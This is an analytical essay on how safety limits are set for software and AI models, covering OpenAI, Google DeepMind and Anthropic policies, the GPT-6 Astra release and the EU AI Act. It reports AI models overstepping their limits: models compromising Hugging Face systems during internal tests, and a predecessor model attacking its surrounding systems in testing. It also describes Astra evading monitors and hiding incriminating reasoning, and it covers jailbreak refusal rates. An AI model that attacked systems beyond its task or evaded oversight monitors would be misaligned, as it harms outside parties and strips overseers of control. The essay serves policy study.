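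In October 1996 a cleaning crew left tape over the sensors that an AeroPerú Boeing 757 used to measure altitude. Flying at night over the Pacific, the pilots distrusted their altitude readings and asked an air traffic controller for their height. The controller read it off a radar display, but that figure came from the aircraft's own faulty measurements. The ground-proximity warning, which used a separate instrument, sounded, but amid a stream of false alarms. The aircraft hit the water and all 70 people on board died, even though the faulty readings didn't control any part of the aircraft.

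The military standard covers some cases of this kind. A warning that cabin oxygen is low doesn't control anything either, but the crew must put on masks at once, so the standard classes the software behind it as semi-autonomous. Because the hazard is catastrophic, the software gets index 1, the same as an autopilot.

Programs are harder to classify when their errors take longer to cause harm. Suppose a program estimates whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a long flight over the sea, and the crew has no other gauge. The crew doesn't have to act immediately, so the program isn't clearly semi-autonomous. It lacks the backups required for the redundant category. It doesn't quite fit the influential category either, because if the estimate is too high, the crew will have to turn back to avoid an accident. A cautious analyst would treat the program as semi-autonomous, but a less cautious one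 could call it influential because it only informs a decision. That would change the index from 1 to 3 and remove the analysis of the design and code.

Giving software more control can also make a system safer. The US Air Force fits F-16 fighters with software that takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. A warning would be useless to a pilot who has blacked out in a tight turn. Pulling up at the wrong moment could kill someone, so the software still needs thorough checking, and the matrix would rightly give it index 1. The Department of Defense states that the index doesn't measure risk, and anyone who assumes it does could conclude that a system that only warns the pilot is safer.

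For some uses, EASA has a better test, based on how far people rely on the output. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposed that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should meet requirements that match the risk. EASA added that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

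The military standard's guidance contains a similar test, separate from the matrix, that rates a software defect by how many independent safeguards would remain between it and a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high with no safeguards left, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. A human action counts as one safeguard, the same as an automatic interlock, which is generous because it makes no allowance for how often people miss things. Elsewhere the standard ranks training and procedures as the least effective way to reduce risk, and advises against relying on them alone when a failure could be catastrophic or critical.

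If the crew's charts and the automatic terrain warning use the same terrain file as the route planner, neither check can catch a hill missing from that file. The planner's terrain data then requires as much evidence when the planner advises the crew as when it flies the aircraft.

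## How AI companies tie safeguards to capability and deployment

Aviation and military engineers can grade software by what it controls because they know which aircraft or weapon it will go into. A company that trains a general-purpose model usually doesn't know where the model will be used. Its safety policy starts instead from the worst things the model could do, or help someone do, and requires stronger safeguards once the model can do them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have such policies. Each takes some account of how people will use the model, but none sets a tolerable failure rate.

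### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm and has two capability thresholds for each:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering without people |
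| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a strong mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

In OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a model with Critical capability could create a new one. OpenAI can't deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework doesn't specify which safeguards would be enough at Critical, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

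OpenAI finds a model's capability level by testing a version that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and tools available. It treats the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. This is sensible for a capability threshold, but the score is of little use to the refund shop, which will run the ordinary version with ordinary settings.

OpenAI sets pass marks for the automated tests in advance, but meeting one indicates only that a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and can order deeper studies. It then recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

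The choice of safeguards depends more on the deployment. OpenAI lists the ways a proposed deployment could lead to severe harm and picks safeguards for each. It also decides how to measure each safeguard and sets an "efficacy threshold" for it. For the risk of malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For the risk that the model misbehaves by itself, it might argue that the model lacks the permissions to do serious damage. Those limited permissions, like the shop's refund limit, are part of the system around the model, and the argument would fail if someone widened them.

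OpenAI also has to reassess a model after a significant change in how it deploys it, such as letting customers retrain it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The shop likewise has to reassess when it raises its refund limit, but OpenAI's rule covers only changes that could increase the risk of severe harm.

The framework lets OpenAI use weaker safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Even then, a series of such adjustments could produce the shifting baseline that Ziosi and colleagues warn about.

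### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now at version 3.1, has tracked and critical capability levels. A model at a critical level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. When Google DeepMind published version 3 in September 2025, it said it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant critical level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use, because a model can do harm inside the company that built it.

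### Anthropic's "capability or usage" thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new types. Another threshold covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The fourth, "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do.

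A misaligned system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. This threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Together, these factors must make it plausible that sabotage by the system could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

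An AI company might have a model suggest changes to the software that trains its next model, with engineers checking every line. Later, the company might let the same model make the changes itself and run the safety tests on the result. The model would be no more capable than before, but the company would rely on it more and would have given it more access, so only the later arrangement might cross the threshold. Of the thresholds in these policies, this one is closest to the control categories in the military matrix.

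Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside major AI companies and perhaps later in government. A hospital that lets a model renew prescriptions also relies on it heavily and gives it sensitive records, but this use wouldn't meet the threshold. A wrong renewal of apixaban, a blood thinner, could kill the patient, but it wouldn't make a global catastrophe more likely.

Terms such as "extensive" and "moderate" leave a lot to judgement, but the research threshold is more precise. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. These conditions measure ability and don't limit how often a model may fail.

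### Why Anthropic dropped fixed safety levels

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied dangerous abilities to AI Safety Levels, each with its own list of required controls. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, stopped using such lists for future models, although Anthropic still uses the levels to describe safeguards it already has. Anthropic found the lists "overly rigid" and said it couldn't specify far in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would work. The policy now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. For a misaligned system, the argument might at first rest on the model's limited abilities. As those grow, the argument would need evidence from code review, monitoring and tests of whether the model tends to deceive people.

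Anthropic had already found the old thresholds hard to apply. In a note from 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In October 2024, it had dropped a sixfold buffer between its tests and the thresholds because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise figure. But uncertainty about the tests is also the reason for having a margin, and the EU's code of practice requires one.

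In another large change, the 2026 rewrite separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't follow unilaterally. Anthropic had previously committed to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

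The worry about competitors is reasonable, but any company, including the least careful one, could use it to justify carrying on. Argued cases have a similar weakness. Two reviewers could accept all the evidence in a case and still disagree about whether it succeeds, because Anthropic's policy doesn't set an acceptable probability of failure. An engineer who argues that a shut-off valve is safe enough has to show that its failure probability is below a figure already set. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

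### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, in August 2026, while it was still developing its model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It therefore tightened security around the model, monitored every use in which Astra acted as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

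OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in some training of the company's newest models. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run but continued smaller ones. On a strict reading, its framework required more than this for a Critical model, because the company hadn't yet specified what safeguards would be enough. OpenAI could fairly reply that it hadn't yet designated Astra as Critical.

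OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. In the August announcement, it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release under the existing framework. OpenAI thus appears to have worked out what Critical required in the same weeks that it was deciding whether Astra met it, which a limit fixed in advance is supposed to prevent.

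The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on that test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

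The case for the safeguards covered both misuse by people and harmful actions Astra might take by itself. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, five attempts would get past the refusals about 36% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including investigations of suspicious accounts and separate programs that screen requests. To judge the whole system, an outsider would need to know how many attacks get past all the layers together.

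OpenAI also tested whether Astra would go beyond its assigned task and try to attack the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra's result is reassuring but can't show that the rate is zero, since even 100 tests without an attempted attack would be compatible with a rate of about 3%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to hide, and that the model breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

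In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Flags count only the misbehaviour that the checks detect. If the checks missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of its predecessor's, the true reduction would be less than half.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers initially had access to the strongest cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend later to more people who defend computer systems. An ordinary subscriber and a vetted security researcher could therefore use the same model under different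 limits.

The monitoring also works differently depending on whether a person is present. If a monitor flags a possibly unauthorised action by Astra, a user in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may get a request to review it before the task continues. When Astra runs inside another company's software, the task stops. A shop that automates refunds this way would have to plan for those stops, because OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

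### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes such restricted access as an industry pattern. Google, for example, has offered a version of Gemini with looser cyber restrictions only to vetted defenders.

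The two products show how one test result can support two different decisions. Both use the same model, with the same ability to find software flaws, but a member of the public and an approved security team pose different risks of misuse. The arrangement also lets defenders fix flaws that a general release might help criminals exploit. It works only if Anthropic vets organisations well and those it approves keep control of their access.

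None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy covers cyberattacks, so none required the cyber restrictions. The policy allows Anthropic to take precautions beyond those it requires, as it did here. But an outsider couldn't have predicted this decision from the thresholds, and they wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from omitting the restrictions.

Neither product's restrictions make its ordinary answers more accurate. If a hospital uses Fable for apixaban renewals, the filters against biological weapons won't prevent the model from misreading a kidney test. The filters could also make a test of the underlying model a poor guide to how the product performs. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June 2026, the safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. If a filter misclassified a pharmacist's question about a toxic dose as dangerous, the hospital might get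 an answer from a model it had never tested. The hospital should therefore test the product it will use, with the safeguards switched on.

### Safeguards for research, staff and the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides safeguards by where a model is in its life. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out the three stages:

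| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic screening and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic screening and later investigation |

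A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm, so it keeps the model away from the internet and monitors everything it does. During internal deployment, the model can reach the internet, staff messages, and OpenAI's source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, even though nobody outside the company can use the model yet. Public release adds far more users, some of whom will deliberately try to cause harm.

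Medical device law mostly concerns products that a maker wants to sell, but a capable AI model can do damage well before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models compromised some systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal tests in July 2026, before any release. A policy that required safeguards only as a condition of release would not have addressed this risk.

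OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls on research. The models haven't finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than customers do, for example by running 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually, which makes it an acting use even though the model has no customers yet.

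For research work, OpenAI has built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to stop the model. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. This expense gives the company a reason to cut back on monitoring if it can't say how much risk the monitoring removes.

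The stages resemble those of the Utah pilot, in which the AI gets more freedom as evidence accumulates. They also share the pilot's main weakness, because OpenAI has described what each review examines but not the result a model needs to pass.

### What the policies leave to customers

OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes nearly all the failures that medical and industrial schemes deal with. A burst chemical tank that killed 20 people would be a disaster for the plant but fall far below OpenAI's threshold. Smaller harms that add up to a large total might not qualify either. If 2,000 hospitals each lost one patient a year to the same model's prescribing errors, the death toll would reach thousands in little more than a year. But OpenAI tracks only dangers that people couldn't create with the tools available before advanced AI, and prescribing errors were already happening then.

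OpenAI says it set a high threshold for the risks its framework covers so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It deals with lesser harms elsewhere, and in 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework because persuasion didn't meet the criteria. Anthropic likewise wants its scaling policy to stay focused on catastrophe, and it addresses other harms through measures such as the usage policy its customers agree to. Both companies handle some legal duties in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

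There is a good case for this division, since a policy covering every refund and prescription might leave too little attention for biological weapons. Some dangers may also need a limit on the model itself, however a customer plans to use it, though people disagree about which ones. But customers may take a company's statement that a model's risks are "sufficiently" low as a general endorsement. OpenAI's judgement that Astra was safe to release covered severe harm, but didn't establish that Astra could renew apixaban prescriptions or would be reliable in dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI (2026) later added to the model's system card.

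Leaving out a tolerable failure rate is easier to defend in some areas than in others. Nobody can estimate the yearly probability of an AI-assisted pandemic with much confidence, so a precise limit on it could give false comfort. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration. OpenAI says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

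Safeguards are easier to measure, and OpenAI reported a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra. Its framework calls for an efficacy threshold for every safeguard, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate Astra had to reach. If it published that threshold before testing, outsiders could see whether 91.5% was a pass and whether the threshold changed for the next model. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks to assess their models, while most companies don't. Outsiders could check a benchmark score for dangerous ability, although it would not be a failure rate.

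### Who checks the company's judgement

When a policy depends on judgement, it matters who makes that judgement. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Either way, customers can't easily tell whether the people who weigh the evidence have enough staff, time and independence.

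OpenAI has since given more outsiders access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. They can publish their findings independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Such assessors could check, for example, whether flags for Astra dropped because its behaviour improved or because detection weakened.

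Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and says it is working towards regular outside review. Its policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the published report leaves out information needed to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for one. Reviewers see almost everything and publish their disagreements, but they have no veto. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by citing the risks that other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

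OpenAI's leadership could release a model over the objections of all four of its assessors, whereas a European maker of a class IIa medical device can't put it on the market until a notified body has certified it.

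## When a limit has to apply to the model itself

A hospital can set a tolerable failure rate for apixaban renewals and switch the system off if it errs too often, but it can't stop a stranger from using the same model to plan a cyberattack. AI companies' capability thresholds are meant for dangers like this, and they apply however customers use the model. Some researchers think setting limits on the model itself misdirects most of the effort.

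### Is safety a property of a model?

In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as many honest emails do. Only the file makes it an attack, and the model never sees the file, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

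They make the same argument about biological weapons and disinformation. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology, so a model could be guaranteed not to help only if it refused all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because a developer has little reason to look for a danger it can't fix.

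They accept some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to produce it. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown agreed. They still consider it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, since this restricts users much less than blocking all emails would.

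That last point weakens the general argument, because it means a refusal can be right even when the model doesn't know the user's purpose. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in 1,000 requests for an email comes from a phisher, whose victims lose $100 on average. Writing the emails causes an average of 10 cents of harm per request, while refusing would cost an honest user perhaps $1. Now suppose one in ten million answers about making a virus more infectious contributes to an attack that does $1 billion of damage, and a refusal costs an honest researcher $20. The expected harm is $100 per answer, which is more than the cost of refusing. The model should therefore write the emails and refuse the virus questions, even though it can't identify the dishonest users in either case.

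The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor consider their argument weaker for accidents, and they agree that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on wrong medical advice. They would not object to a hospital measuring how often a model gives wrong advice about apixaban.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment. Choosing between them takes careful judgement, and Cullen sees little use in blanket statements that exclude either. This seems right, but someone setting a limit needs a way to choose. One way is to ask whether anyone downstream of the developer could recognise the harmful use and stop it.

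### Four cases

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can then run the model. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that there is typically no way to know that someone is using a published model to plan a biological attack, because it runs on that person's own computer. Users can also remove the safety training or download a copy without it. Nobody can reliably classify uses or enforce a limit after publication, so developers have to apply any limit before they publish.

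Limits built into a product don't help when people can download the model's weights. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover imagines a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", and argues that the intelligence of the model inside doesn't matter. That is true of the finished system, but the restriction is in the program around the model, and someone who downloads the weights can leave that program out.

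Testing also has to allow for changes to the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that auditors who only send inputs and read outputs can't assess what a modified version might do. They need full access to try removing the safeguards or training the model further.

Restricting all published models would have a drawback. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, who otherwise depends on a company's permission and rules. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more capable models, which would not affect most small ones. For example, a model that can do little more than sort refund emails is safe to publish even though nobody can monitor it.

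Narayanan and Kapoor would judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. With other researchers, they found that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from intimate images made without consent. The method is still useful, but the finding on software flaws is too old to rely on. Publishing a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra would add far more risk than publishing one from early 2024.

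Someone who steals unpublished weights can use the model as freely as someone who downloads published ones. The shop's limit on automatic refunds doesn't protect the underlying model, and a usage policy doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it. The developer has to secure the weights before they are worth stealing, which may be before training ends. How much security the weights need depends on what the model can do, so a capability threshold is the right kind of limit even if the developer sells only a harmless product.

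A developer that runs the model on its own computers can look for misuse by unknown customers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that judging an account from hundreds of queries is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. Reviewing accounts this way can catch a phishing campaign that lasts for weeks, but it is a poor defence when a few answers could give someone what they need to cause a disaster, because the review may come too late. Checking who the customer is, as Anthropic does before it gives an organisation access to Claude Mythos, can supply some of the context that a few queries lack.

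During training and testing, a model has no customer and no declared purpose. When OpenAI's models compromised some of Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, only OpenAI was in a position to prevent it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who is responsible for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Context matters here too, since a properly isolated model couldn't have reached another company. But the developer controls that context and has to know what the model can do before it can choose adequate isolation.

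### What experts would measure

If a limit applies to a model, someone has to choose what to measure. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues ran a survey about this choice, inviting 268 members of an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside the network. Of these, 166 took part. Those who gave their sector were split roughly evenly among universities, government, business and civil society, and nearly a third of those who gave a location lived in the United States.

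Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Different thresholds should serve different roles and use different measures | 1.13 |
| Some thresholds should rest on capabilities and safeguards | 1.13 |
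| Some thresholds should rest on the probability and severity of harm | 1.07 |
| Some capabilities should be unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 |
| Training compute should help identify systems that need closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should rest on training compute | 0.28 |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it more easily than they can check a capability. But better methods let developers train more capable models with the same compute. In a public consultation with 45 participants, 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and one described it as "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". Another 14 comments suggested thresholds based on the deployment context or the number of users.

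Participants from the private sector were less keen on extra scrutiny. On average, they rated using compute to select systems for closer examination at −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. For separate thresholds for open models, the averages were −0.42 and 0.52. Companies have an obvious interest in avoiding such rules, though their staff may also know more about what compute doesn't predict. Only about a fifth of participants worked in business, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

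### The EU AI Act regulates both

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, high-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and controlling safety equipment in transport. Providers of systems for these uses must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Neither set of duties specifies a tolerable failure rate.

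The provider of a general-purpose model has extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to *GPAI models*, which reproduces parts of the law, the provider must test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if every customer uses the model for something harmless.

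The compute figure is only a first filter, roughly the role the survey's participants supported. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below that figure. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* (Mishcon de Reya) lists the factors it must consider, including the model's size and training data.

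The filter may soon catch too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ operations within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating the threshold. France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Raising the threshold would let regulators concentrate on the largest models, but it could also exempt a smaller, more efficient model with dangerous abilities unless the Commission noticed it.

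The start dates for the high-risk rules and the general-purpose model duties are now far apart. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but it didn't delay the general-purpose model duties, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms.

| Rule | Applies from |
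|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and exams | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

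A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply to it is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

The Commission can now evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National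 authorities will police many of the high-risk uses, and by March only eight countries had given the Commission a point of contact.

The Act is weakest on harm before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept a dangerous model for its own research could argue that the Act's duties don't apply.

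The new ban on intimate images deals with the missing-context problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A company may develop a model that can make such images, but it can't sell a system intended to make them without consent, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards can be in the model, such as training it to refuse, or around it, such as filters and checks for abuse. A user breaks the ban only by using the system for the forbidden purpose. The provider therefore has to limit what the system readily does, while the user is responsible for facts that the provider can't know, such as whether the person in the picture agreed.

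### Choosing where to put the limit

Someone deciding where a limit belongs can work through four steps for each kind of harm:

1. List the routes from the model to the harm, including stolen or published weights and the developer's own tests.
2. For each route, look for someone downstream who could recognise the harmful use and stop it in time. If every serious route has such a person, limit the product or the use.
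3. If a route has no such person, compare the expected harm with the cost of restricting everyone. If the harm is larger, limit the model by securing it, restricting access, withholding its weights or stopping its development.
4. If people downstream can stop the harm on some routes but not others, use both kinds of limit.

Applied to the examples so far, the steps give these results:

| Harm | Who could stop it downstream | Where to put the limit |
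|---|---|---|
| Wrong apixaban renewal | The hospital | The use |
| Phishing | Email providers | The use |
| Help with a biological weapon | Nobody reliably | The model |
| Help with cyberattacks | Owners of the target systems, in part | Both |
| Intimate images without consent | App makers and websites, in part | Both |
| Attack by a model during internal tests | Nobody reliably | The model |

For cyberattacks, whether the model itself needs a limit depends on how capable it is. A weak model that only explains well-known flaws needs no special limit, because system owners can fix those flaws. If a model can find new flaws faster than owners can fix them, the developer has to restrict access and should work through the steps again before publishing the weights.

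## Whether test results carry over from advice to action

After a year of using a model to advise doctors on apixaban, a hospital would have results from hundreds of real patients. If it then wanted the model to renew prescriptions by itself, some of those results would count as evidence, because the model would read the same records and make the same judgement. But acting takes more steps than advising, and nobody would check the model's work between those steps.

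### Many steps in a row

Advice often consists of one answer, which a person can check. To act on that answer, an agent may have to find the right patient, read the latest blood tests, fill in an order, send it and record what it did. If each step succeeds with probability s and the steps fail independently, the agent gets through n steps with probability sⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
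|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To finish 100 steps 99.9% of the time, an agent could fail at only about one step in 100,000.

The formula underestimates how often agents succeed when they can notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent succeeds at 99% of steps and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, it gets through 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Agents already recover well from some faults. When Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. But a tool that times out usually returns an error message, which makes the fault easier to notice than a misread kidney test. Agents also have to fix errors in time. If an agent sends a refund and then finds it read the wrong order, it can report the mistake but may not be able to get the money back.

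The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but many failures share a cause. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so if every run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed every time on only about one task in 64.

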